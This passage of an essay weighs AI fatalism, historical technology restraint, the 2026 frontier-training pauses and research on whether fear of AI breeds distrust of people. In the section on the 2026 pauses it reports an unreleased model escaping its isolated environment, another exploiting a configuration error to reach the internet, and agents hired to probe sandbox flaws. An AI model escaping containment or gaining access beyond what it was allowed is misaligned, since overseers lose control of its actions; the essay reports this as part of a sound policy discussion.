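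The two actions are equally unlikely to matter. If neither can do harm, each has one chance in a thousand of saving everyone, and the other 999 times the result is the same as if nobody had acted. Many people would still feel that the first is hopeless and the second worthwhile, because at 90 percent, whoever acts will probably see the catastrophe happen anyway, and it is natural to call that failure. Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity" refers to continuing to work for small improvements in the chance of survival when the odds are very bad.

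The formula doesn't favour every action, either. If the same money could save ten million people from malaria, it would be better spent on that, whether the AI risk was 90 percent or 10 percent. An action can also raise the risk, making p₁ higher than p₀ and the benefit negative. People who oppose slowing AI down often believe that doing so would have this effect, because they expect a less careful developer to take the lead.

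### When high risk and weak action have the same cause

A fatalist can accept the formula but object that the example assumed, without argument, that the action would lower a 90 percent risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Whatever makes p₀ so high may also make the difference between p₀ and p₁ tiny.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of building an AI that kills everyone. Humanity survives only if all ten fail to build it, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, so the risk is about 99.9 percent. If one company gives up, the risk falls to about 99.8 percent. If that company were the only one, giving up would cut the risk from 50 percent to zero. Having more companies therefore raises the total risk and reduces how much any one of them can lower it by stopping.

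This is a good reply, and it explains why half-measures can look futile. If five of the ten companies withdrew, the risk would still be about 97 percent. If nine withdrew, it would be 50 percent, and if all ten did, it would be zero. So the example supports despair about one company acting alone, but an agreement that bound all ten would remove a nearly certain risk. To justify fatalism, someone would have to show that no joint action would be effective either.

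The fatalist's case would be stronger if dangerous AI needed only cheap, common hardware, since an enormous number of people could then build it. At present, training a frontier model takes huge data centres, and very few firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The case would also be stronger if rivals immediately made up for any company's pause, if earlier agreements on dangerous technology had collapsed even when all the main parties had joined, or if safety researchers achieved nothing with extra time. A high p₀ alone does not show that acting is pointless, since a risk can also be high merely because nobody has yet tried to reduce it.

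### People who stop saving for retirement

Some people change how they live because of what they expect from AI. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, an older article, reports that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. He also heard from people who had stopped because they expected AI to create so much abundance that nobody would need a pension. In the same article, LeCun complained that pessimists become depressed and give up. Members of an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development described trouble sleeping and eating, and one wrote about months of grief.

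These anecdotes don't show how common such behaviour is, and Chollet and LeCun are not neutral observers, since both think the fears are absurd.

Stopping all saving is also a poor response to most forecasts. Someone who expects a 10 percent chance of catastrophe before she retires still has a 90 percent chance of needing her pension. Even the woman in the earlier example, whose figure was 82 percent, has an 18 percent chance of growing old, possibly with no money. Only near-certainty of extinction or paradise, or a much better use for the money now, would justify saving nothing.

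Giving up a pension isn't necessarily fatalism. A person could stop saving because she expects AI to kill her, and spend the money on a campaign that she thinks might prevent that. She would be extremely pessimistic but still believe that what people do makes a difference.

### Does technology choose for us?

If technological determinism were true, it would supply the missing evidence that even joint action fails. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of its bleakest versions in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning every method people adopt for efficiency, including machines and ways of organising offices and armies. Once a more efficient method exists, he argued, people no longer really choose it, because comparing results settles which method they use. Each new method also creates problems that people try to solve with further technique.

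It is easy to apply Ellul's account to AI. A company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does, and a country that holds back its AI may fear a rival's army. Yet Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, he wrote that his account described what would happen if people went on as they were. He said that a general war, an intervention by God, or enough people waking up to the danger could change the course. On this reading, he is gloomy about how people will behave but leaves open what they could do if they tried.

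Determinists have better evidence in the history of simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. When the necessary knowledge is available, removing any one inventor probably delays an invention very little. This shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that a society has to fund, permit and deploy whatever someone can invent, and a frontier model needs far more funding and electricity than a telephone did.

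Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, argues in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that determinism hides the human decisions and the power behind technical change, making a choice look like a necessity. In a British survey by the institute she leads, 70 percent of respondents said it would be difficult or impossible for them to avoid AI. She thinks this feeling of powerlessness adds to resentment, and she points to things people can do together, such as suing over copyright, protesting against data centres and writing to their members of parliament.

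The survey result fits her argument well, since a person who can't avoid AI alone may still be able to change it with others. But her examples mainly concern how companies use AI and where they build data centres. Protesters who keep a data centre out of their town may only move it to another one, and a successful copyright suit would make training more expensive without making it safer. These examples are evidence that the public has some influence, but only weak evidence that it could stop a superintelligence.

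### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

AI developers make a determinist argument of their own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He is also giving a reason for his own company to exist.

The argument depends on three claims: that someone else would build the same system, that they would do it just as soon, and that theirs would be at least as dangerous. It can fail on any of them. Even if a company's withdrawal delays a dangerous system by only a year, that year may be valuable. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

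The people who use the argument also help to make it true, because each company in a race gives the others a reason to keep racing. Amodei concedes in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a company leading the field also accelerates it. He believes Anthropic makes up for this through a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract good staff and rivals copy them to compete. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in doing so, Anthropic also draws others into racing towards superintelligence, and that even the "top" is far from safe enough.

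The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they reasonably feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that the Germans were far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but almost all of his colleagues stayed and the work continued.

The argument is partly true. According to a commentary from Fudan University, a report on a possible pause in AI development reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially and achieve much less for safety. The report therefore proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, under conditions that others could verify. If rivals would carry on, that can be a reason to build, but it is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement with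 them. Which response is realistic depends partly on what people have managed before.

### Restraint that held, and restraint that failed

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued against colleagues who worried about AI but dismissed slowing it down as impossible. She listed technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, genetic modification of humans, nuclear power, some biological and chemical weapons, and a great deal of medical research. Several of these could have brought money or military advantage, and many countries held back without a formal treaty.

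The list shows that restraint is possible, but it isn't a fair sample. Grace acknowledges that some weapons may have been less useful than they sounded, so that giving them up was a small sacrifice. Some of the restraint was also unwise, since countries that turned against nuclear power often burned more coal instead. The individual cases are more informative than the length of the list, because they suggest what restraint depends on.

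Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. Determinists should find this surprising, since the technique is far cheaper than training a frontier model. But He Jiankui's experiment shows that a widely shared norm may not stop one determined person. A single violation harms a few children at most in germline editing, but might kill everyone if it produced an uncontrollable superintelligence.

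The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the most complete success. Relatively few companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls once it saw a market for substitutes. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer members later paid poorer ones to switch. The agreement also survived cheating: in 2018 scientists found from air measurements that somebody was again emitting one of the banned gases. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the discovery. AI governance does not yet have a comparable way to detect violations, and nobody offers a harmless substitute for superintelligence that is equally profitable.

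The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, and by the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads. But only nine countries have the bomb today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Restraint came too late to prevent the arms race, but it did keep most countries out of it. Nuclear inspectors could look for plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI inspectors might be able to look for advanced chips in a similar way.

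Biological weapons show how restraint can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention did not provide for inspections. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had ended its programme in 1969.

All these cases differ from AI in some important way, and none involved countries holding back a technology that so many companies expected to get rich from. But they rule out the claim that people always build whatever they can. They also suggest that an agreement on AI would need a way of detecting violations that works before the first serious one.

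### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed down in 2026, at least briefly. Until then, the evidence had supported people who doubted that any would. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment. In September another of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training its most capable models.

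OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming training 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified the company's fixes for those. This is decent evidence that even an 11-day pause can be useful, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word for some of the fixes.

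Anthropic's delay was different because no accident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, until at least January. He stressed that the decision was proactive (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees are following, while smaller-scale research continues.

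Critics question how much this amounts to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, that the company alone decides when the pause ends, and that it released new products in September and November as usual. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. The piece takes this as a reason to believe that the company did delay something, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

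Even taken at face value, the delay would gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that putting off pre-training by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think their model slightly understates the effect. Gaining the extra year Amodei hopes for would take well over a hundred such delays, if their effects simply added up. A 14-day wait after every new model would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

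These figures come from a model of events that nobody has observed, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. They also measure only delay, while moving a hundred people into safety work or protecting a model against theft could lower the risk without slowing anything down. If these estimates are right, determinists are wrong to say that slowing down has no effect, but a six-week pause gives humanity little extra time.

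The pauses are even weaker evidence of what companies would do if restraint meant losing the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but neither has yet stopped for long enough to find out how large that disadvantage is. Amodei describes his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He says self-regulation is not enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

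### From promises to rules

Before either company's autumn pause, some employees had called on the industry in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to prepare to slow down if necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi describes how the attack on Hugging Face then made many readers far more alarmed. Amodei took up the letter's language in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

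The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed later that month, recommends similar outside scrutiny, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A fatalist can still say that nothing binding has happened. That is a serious claim, but a much weaker one than he could have made a year earlier, when he could have said that nothing of the kind would happen.

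There are obstacles to going further. Trump has refused to slow the industry down. The longer Chinese version of the same news analysis, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also rejects the case for slowing down. It adds that if competitors agreed among themselves to go slower, American law might treat this as collusion, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A government could remove the legal obstacle fairly easily, but it can't legislate away Nvidia's interest in selling more chips.

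On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't specify what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei was more specific and asked for a law letting regulators block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally.

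Yet Amodei also believes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This is a surprising addition to his main argument, which is that building AI is not a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks people can change the size of the danger, but he treats the arrival of the technology more or less as a given. These views are consistent, but the second needs as much support as the first. His fear that authoritarian states would develop the technology first is a reason against stopping unilaterally, but a weaker reason against an agreement that included those states, if others could verify that they kept to it.

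Lifland accepts that such an agreement might fail. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China allows, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. His group wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The country would resume research only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

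## How can fear of AI turn into distrust of people?

The people who build frontier AI often say it could be catastrophic, yet most keep building it. Someone who notices this may think less of politicians, other people, or humankind as a whole. This doesn't necessarily follow, but psychologists and political scientists have studied several ways that thinking about intelligent machines changes how people see one another. Most of their work concerns robots and jobs, so it applies only indirectly to fears of extinction.

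### Who takes a dark view of AI

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, uses the phrase "existential mood" for a public mood that grows out of assumptions about whether extinction is possible, how likely it is, whether it could happen soon and what might cause it. According to the essay *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), nearly everyone believed for most of Western history that humanity was indestructible. Then, in the early 1850s, physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and saw that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable. A vague sense of inevitable doom spread among intellectuals and, through novels such as H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, to other readers.

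The phrase describes well how many people talk about AI in 2026, but it doesn't explain why they feel that way or what the feeling does to them. None of the questions Torres lists is about whether people are good, and the earlier mood shows that people can feel dread without contempt. When Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that everything people had achieved would perish with the solar system, he mourned "the noonday brightness of human genius". Nobody was to blame for that fate, but people are making AI, so anyone who dreads it has somebody to be angry with.

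Extreme fear of AI was not the norm among Americans in the summer of 2023. That June, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 of them for *P(doom) Versus AI Optimism*, after asking about half to chat with a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The "new research" was nearly three years old when the article appeared and predates the incidents and resignations of 2026, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

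Pessimism about AI's economic effects is more common. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 percent of respondents expected AI to lower wages and employment and give consumers worse goods at higher prices. Another 33.5 percent expected it to complement workers' skills and benefit companies and consumers in at least some ways. The rest were sceptical that AI would have much effect or very unsure what it would do.

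Guingrich and Graziano also found that lonelier and more neurotic people were less favourable about AI's large-scale effects, while agreeable, sociable and self-confident people were more favourable, as were those who knew more about technology. This complicates any theory that fear of AI produces distrust, because disagreeable and lonely people may already think less of others and may be readier to fear AI for the same reasons. Fear of AI and cynicism could therefore be correlated in a survey even if the fear didn't cause the cynicism.

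To test the whole path from belief in an AI catastrophe to misanthropy, researchers would have to change what a random half of their participants believed about the danger, then measure what both halves thought of humankind, preferably again some months later. None of the studies of the separate steps did this. Their participants read about lost jobs or watched a robot dance, then answered questions about democracy, immigrants or working conditions.

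### From lost jobs to distrust of democracy

The best evidence for any single step from fear of AI to distrust of people concerns work and politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) adds that this view is especially widespread in richer countries. People who held it were less satisfied with democracy and less involved in the politics of technology, such as by discussing it or helping to shape policy. Both associations remained after the researchers controlled for political, social and technology-related differences.

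A survey can't show whether expecting AI to take jobs lowers people's trust in government, because people who already distrust their government may expect it to let AI take their jobs. So the researchers ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States, using nationally representative samples and registering their plans in advance. Participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI. An American experiment with 400 people, which Granulo and colleagues had described in a preprint, gave the same result.

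Participants were randomly assigned to a story, so the stories very probably caused the difference, but it may have been small. If the researchers split 1,200 people evenly, a gap of about a ninth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) would have been statistically significant. The study also compared a gloomy story with a cheerful one, so some of the gap may have come from the cheerful story raising people's trust. And participants said just after reading what they would be willing to do, which is weaker evidence than their behavior a month later.

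It is also unclear why the gloomy story had this effect. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* says the study did not examine the exact psychological mechanisms. Readers may have blamed politicians for failing to protect them. They may have concluded that politics can't affect technology, which would be closer to fatalism than to cynicism. Or they may have felt worse and so answered every question more negatively. The researchers suggest telling the public that democratic choices can still shape AI's effects, which would help most if the second explanation were right.

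Many people who fear job losses from AI still want the government to act. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the respondents with the most pessimistic economic expectations favoured taxing and regulating AI. This is compatible with the Granulo experiments, since a person can want a law but have little confidence in the politicians who would write it.

Someone can lose a great deal of trust in democracy without coming to distrust human nature. A woman who thinks her parliament serves big business may have great faith in her neighbours, and may distrust the parliament because she thinks it ignores them. The experiments' main outcomes were trust in democracy and willingness to take part in politics, and neither measures cynicism about people in general.

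### Feeling inferior to a machine

In 1942 the German philosopher Günther Anders, then a refugee in California, went to an exhibition of new machines with a friend. The friend grew quiet, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought he was ashamed of his hands because they seemed clumsy and old-fashioned next to such precise machines. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*, 1956) he named this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth. Anders thought even the makers of wonderful machines were ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured, because engineers can redesign a machine and replace its parts, while human bodies stay much as they are and then die.

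One man hiding his hands is weak evidence, and Anders was interpreting his friend's behavior, not testing a hypothesis. Promethean shame is also about performance, whereas misanthropy is a moral judgment. I can be embarrassed by how badly I multiply without concluding that people are wicked. The two might still be connected, if people who get used to judging one another as products come to care less about how others are treated.

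In their experimental paper *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) proposed that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as more human and also see humans as more like machines. Because people still credit machines with less of a mind than humans, the comparison lowers their view of humans.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour, then rated their support for unpleasant ways of managing workers, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 3.04 among those who watched the dancing and 2.64 among those who watched the parkour. Later experiments used real money. In one, 65 percent of participants who read that AI was becoming emotionally perceptive chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one, despite also reading about harsh conditions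 in Amazon's warehouses. Among those who read that AI still failed to understand emotions, 52 percent chose the Amazon card. In another experiment, people could give a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff. Half gave it after reading about a virtual assistant that summarised customers' details, compared with 37 percent after reading about one that adapted to customers' emotional needs.

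Kim and McGill's experiments count against Anders's account of the cause, under which an overwhelmingly superior machine should make people look worst. In one, they told some of the 451 participants that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. People who watched the ordinary robot dance attributed less humanity to others than people who watched it do parkour, but among those told of the superhuman vision, the dance group attributed more. Another experiment, with 651 people, compared a program that offered sensitive therapy with one that made brilliant medical diagnoses, and only the therapy program led people to see others as less human.

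These results suggest that a friendly chatbot is more likely to lower people's view of humanity than the thought of a superintelligence, which would be very unlike a person. The results don't entirely refute Anders, because he wrote about how people see themselves, while Kim and McGill studied how people see others. But they count against the idea that people look down on one another because machines outperform humans.

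People can apparently treat others as less than fully human without forming a lower opinion of humanity. In their first experiment, Kim and McGill also asked participants how much they liked humans in general and how optimistic they were about them. The two groups gave almost identical answers, although one was more willing to feed factory workers on shakes.

The effects were modest, and several were barely statistically significant. Kim and McGill registered every study in advance and found the same pattern repeatedly, which makes a fluke less likely. Still, they measured attitudes and choices minutes after a brief exposure, and they claim only that these changed "at least transiently". They did not test whether years of daily conversation with chatbots would have a larger effect, or none once the novelty wore off.

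### Trusting machines because people seem untrustworthy

Distrust of people can also come first. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) studied how people judge automated content moderation, where software decides whether a post breaks a website's rules. Some users assume that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, while others assume that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. Molina and Sundar wanted to know who would make each assumption.

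Users who trusted other people less trusted the AI's decisions more. Sundar, a professor at Penn State, said these users seem to think machines are objective and free from ideological bias. Experienced technology users tended to trust the AI less because they doubted that software could understand the subtleties of human language.

This is a correlation in one narrow setting. Someone may prefer software to a biased moderator and still not want it to run an army. The correlation also doesn't explain how fear of AI makes people cynical. It suggests a possible effect of cynicism instead, which is that people who have stopped trusting one another may be more willing to hand decisions to AI. If enough of them did, they would help bring about the gradual loss of human control that some pessimists fear.

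A person could go further and conclude that AI deserves to take over. That would be a form of AI successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or at least acceptable. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit instead attributes the view's appeal to the relief it offers people troubled by what AI may do to humanity. Molina and Sundar's moderation study doesn't show which explanation is better.

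### Robots, immigrants and fellow humans

Research on automation suggests that a threat can turn people against one another or bring them together. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants in total. Seven of the studies used American and European data collected between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers tended to have more negative attitudes to immigrants, even after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as companies moving jobs abroad. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz think people who fear automation may see immigrants both as competitors for the remaining jobs and as a threat to their group's values and status.

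In the final study, participants imagined a company that needed to cut costs and decided what percentage of different kinds of workers to lay off. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* explains that some participants read that the company was restructuring, while others read that it was automating. Those who read about automation chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants. This is better evidence of cause than the surveys, although the layoffs were hypothetical.

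People may blame immigrants for harm caused by automation. *Misattributed blame* (2021) reports that in a 2016 national survey, American workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to want limits on immigration. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three studies to test whether telling people about automation would change such views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that her participants' views on immigration and trade didn't shift in either direction, even when she showed them that automation was the greater risk to jobs.

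Jackson, Castelo and Gray found the opposite of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They reasoned that a Christian and a Muslim have a lot in common when compared with a robot. In one of their six studies, 599 people rated how acceptable they would find immigrants and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation as doctors, politicians or partners for their children. Half also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the humans almost eight points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

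Another study asked 729 participants to hand out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community. When the community was all human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average. When it also included robots, the gap was $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. Across all six studies, people who thought about robots showed less prejudice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a difference that size, roughly 60 percent of people who had robots in mind would show less prejudice than the average person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if robots made no difference.

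I'm not sure how much of this is real fellow feeling. A person could rate immigrants higher just because almost any human seems acceptable as a son-in-law compared with a robot, without feeling any closer to immigrants. Jackson and colleagues tried to test for closeness directly, and people who had been thinking about robots did identify with more human groups, or with humanity as a whole. In one of those two studies, however, thinking about robots made no overall difference to prejudice. In the researchers' data from 37 countries, explicit prejudice had instead increased more in the countries that had automated fastest, partly because of rising unemployment.

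Jackson and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes towards other humans depend on how they picture automation. Those who picture robots as a distinct group of beings may come to see other humans as "us", but those who picture a self-checkout till see fewer jobs and more competition for them. Fear of AI could plausibly work either way. Someone who imagines a hostile superintelligence may feel new loyalty to other humans, while someone who thinks of the danger as an American or Chinese project may mainly become angrier with Americans or Chinese people.

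Neither solidarity with all humans nor resentment of immigrants is misanthropy. Solidarity is close to its opposite, and people who resent immigrants usually think rather well of their own group. There is fairly good evidence that automation can affect how groups feel about each other, though whether it improves or worsens those feelings depends on circumstances. This evidence gives little reason to expect automation to cause contempt for humanity.

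### From a few companies to the whole species

The remaining step is to reason that AI's builders know the danger and continue anyway, so people in general behave this way. This inference is mistaken, though it is easy to see why someone would find it persuasive. It is the most direct route from fear of AI to misanthropy because it ends in a judgement about humankind.

People who think the work of frontier AI developers is too dangerous tend not to apply for jobs there, or they leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain are disproportionately people who think the danger is small, think they can handle it better than their rivals, or are willing to take the risk for money or fame. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how the people who stayed away would behave.

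A second problem is that it takes only one group to build a dangerous system. Suppose that 100 groups are able to build one, and that each has an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to. (The figures are invented.) The probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994,

or more than 99 percent, although on average 95 of the 100 would refuse. An observer who sees somebody building it has learned almost nothing about the typical group. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg discuss a version of this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016): when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the one most optimistic about it is likely to take it, even if the others rightly judge it to be harmful.

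People also tend to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains much of it. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess what the writers really thought. Students who knew that the writers had been assigned a side still judged those who defended Castro to be more sympathetic to him. An AI executive has more freedom than those writers, since she can resign, and she is responsible for staying. But when she says that a rival would take her company's place, she is describing a real pressure, which could explain why she continues even if she isn't greedy.

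A cynic can reply to this defence that if almost anyone in her position would do the same, her conduct does reveal something unflattering about people in general. That is a better argument than the original one, but it is now a claim about how people respond to a particular kind of competition. Supporting it requires evidence about what others do in similar positions, including those who resign. It also leaves open whether the same people would behave well under rules that bound their rivals too.

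Some evidence from politics suggests that people generalise from bad examples in this way. Kim and McGill cite a 1992 study by Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, in which thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general. Yet the same participants rated other, named politicians as more trustworthy, presumably because these looked good by comparison. If AI executives have a similar effect, people who see them as typical human beings may think less of everyone, while those who see them as a separate class of reckless billionaires may think better of their own friends.

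Most people have never had a say in whether a company trains its next AI model, and many people who expect AI to do harm want governments to restrain it. A misanthrope can reply that the rest of us share the blame because we buy the products and elect governments that permit them. This is a moral argument about complicity, and we can't settle it by looking at how a few companies behave.

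## Does the way AI is being built justify condemning humanity?

A misanthrope who blames humanity for the AI race has to show that the conduct of a few companies reflects the character of everyone else. Philosophers have worked out what such an argument requires, though mostly by considering other evidence, such as war, slavery and the treatment of animals.

Only a handful of philosophers defend misanthropy openly. David Benatar, best known for arguing that people should not have children, is one of the few to accept the label. David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) condemns humanity for what people do to animals. Svoboda's *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy* (2022) defends what he calls cognitivist misanthropy, the judgement that humanity is morally bad, but rejects the hatred that often goes with it. Kidd, who treats misanthropy as a condemnation of humankind's moral character,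 takes much of his account from Cooper.

### The argument and the confinement reply

Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Human beings show grave moral failings, such as cruelty, greed and indifference to suffering.
2. These failings are ubiquitous, meaning that they occur in nearly every part of human life.
3. They are also entrenched, meaning that they belong to the way people live, work and govern, so a little moral effort would not remove them.
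4. A negative verdict on humankind as a whole is therefore warranted.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Svoboda's evidence includes genocides, slavery and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he tells readers who think some of these were justified to leave them out, since plenty of others remain. Cooper also looks at everyday conduct. *Virtuous Misanthropes* (Halwani, 2024) summarises the failings Cooper lists as six clusters: hatred, loutishness, mindlessness (which includes carelessness), bad faith (which includes self-deception), vanity and greed.

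The second and third premises are meant to block what Kidd calls confinement strategies. A defender of humanity can admit that people do terrible things but confine the blame to unusual people, such as psychopaths, or to unusual conditions, such as civil war. If greed appeared only during famines, we would blame the famines, but greed in rich and peaceful countries is harder to explain away. The misanthrope therefore has to show that the failings are normal.

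To condemn humanity, one must also decide how to weigh good against bad, since people rescue strangers as well as murder them. Svoboda accepts what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis, that a wrong counts for more than an equally large good. He says that if a woman has murdered one person and saved five, the murder matters more than the rescues in judging her. He thinks this is common sense, since nobody stops condemning a child abuser on learning that he also did charity work.

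The thesis makes a negative verdict easier to reach but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose people in some society save 20 lives for every murder they commit. The verdict on that society is positive if a murder cancels out 10 rescues and negative if it cancels out 30, and we can't tell by common sense which figure is right. Svoboda himself thinks such calculations are impossible in practice. People also ordinarily apply the asymmetry only to the murderer, and don't think worse of his neighbours.

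### Do AI companies show what humanity is like?

Svoboda's book opens with a story about an imaginary planet, meant to illustrate climate change, though it could almost be about AI. A space probe discovers an intelligent species that is driving others to extinction and endangering itself. The species understands the cause and could afford the remedy, but its powerful members prefer short-term gains. A few members protest, but others dismiss them as kooks, and the majority don't care very much. Svoboda expects us to judge this species harshly, then points out how closely it resembles our own.

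The AI race differs from Svoboda's story in two ways. First, his species knows what the danger is and how to avert it, whereas AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty, and even the most worried disagree about whether a pause would help. Second, most of his species is indifferent, while many people on our planet want governments to restrain AI.

Critics of the AI race most often point to greed, recklessness and rivalry. If executives believe their own warnings, the charge of recklessness is serious, because they are imposing a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. They would need a very good excuse. They usually say that a less careful rival would otherwise build powerful AI first, but this excuse is only as strong as the evidence for it.

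Even if the charge against the executives were proven, it would not show that everyone shares their failing, since few people make the decisions and some of the executives' own employees have objected or resigned. This is a good reason to confine the blame to the decision-makers, although they are unusually ambitious rather than psychopathic.

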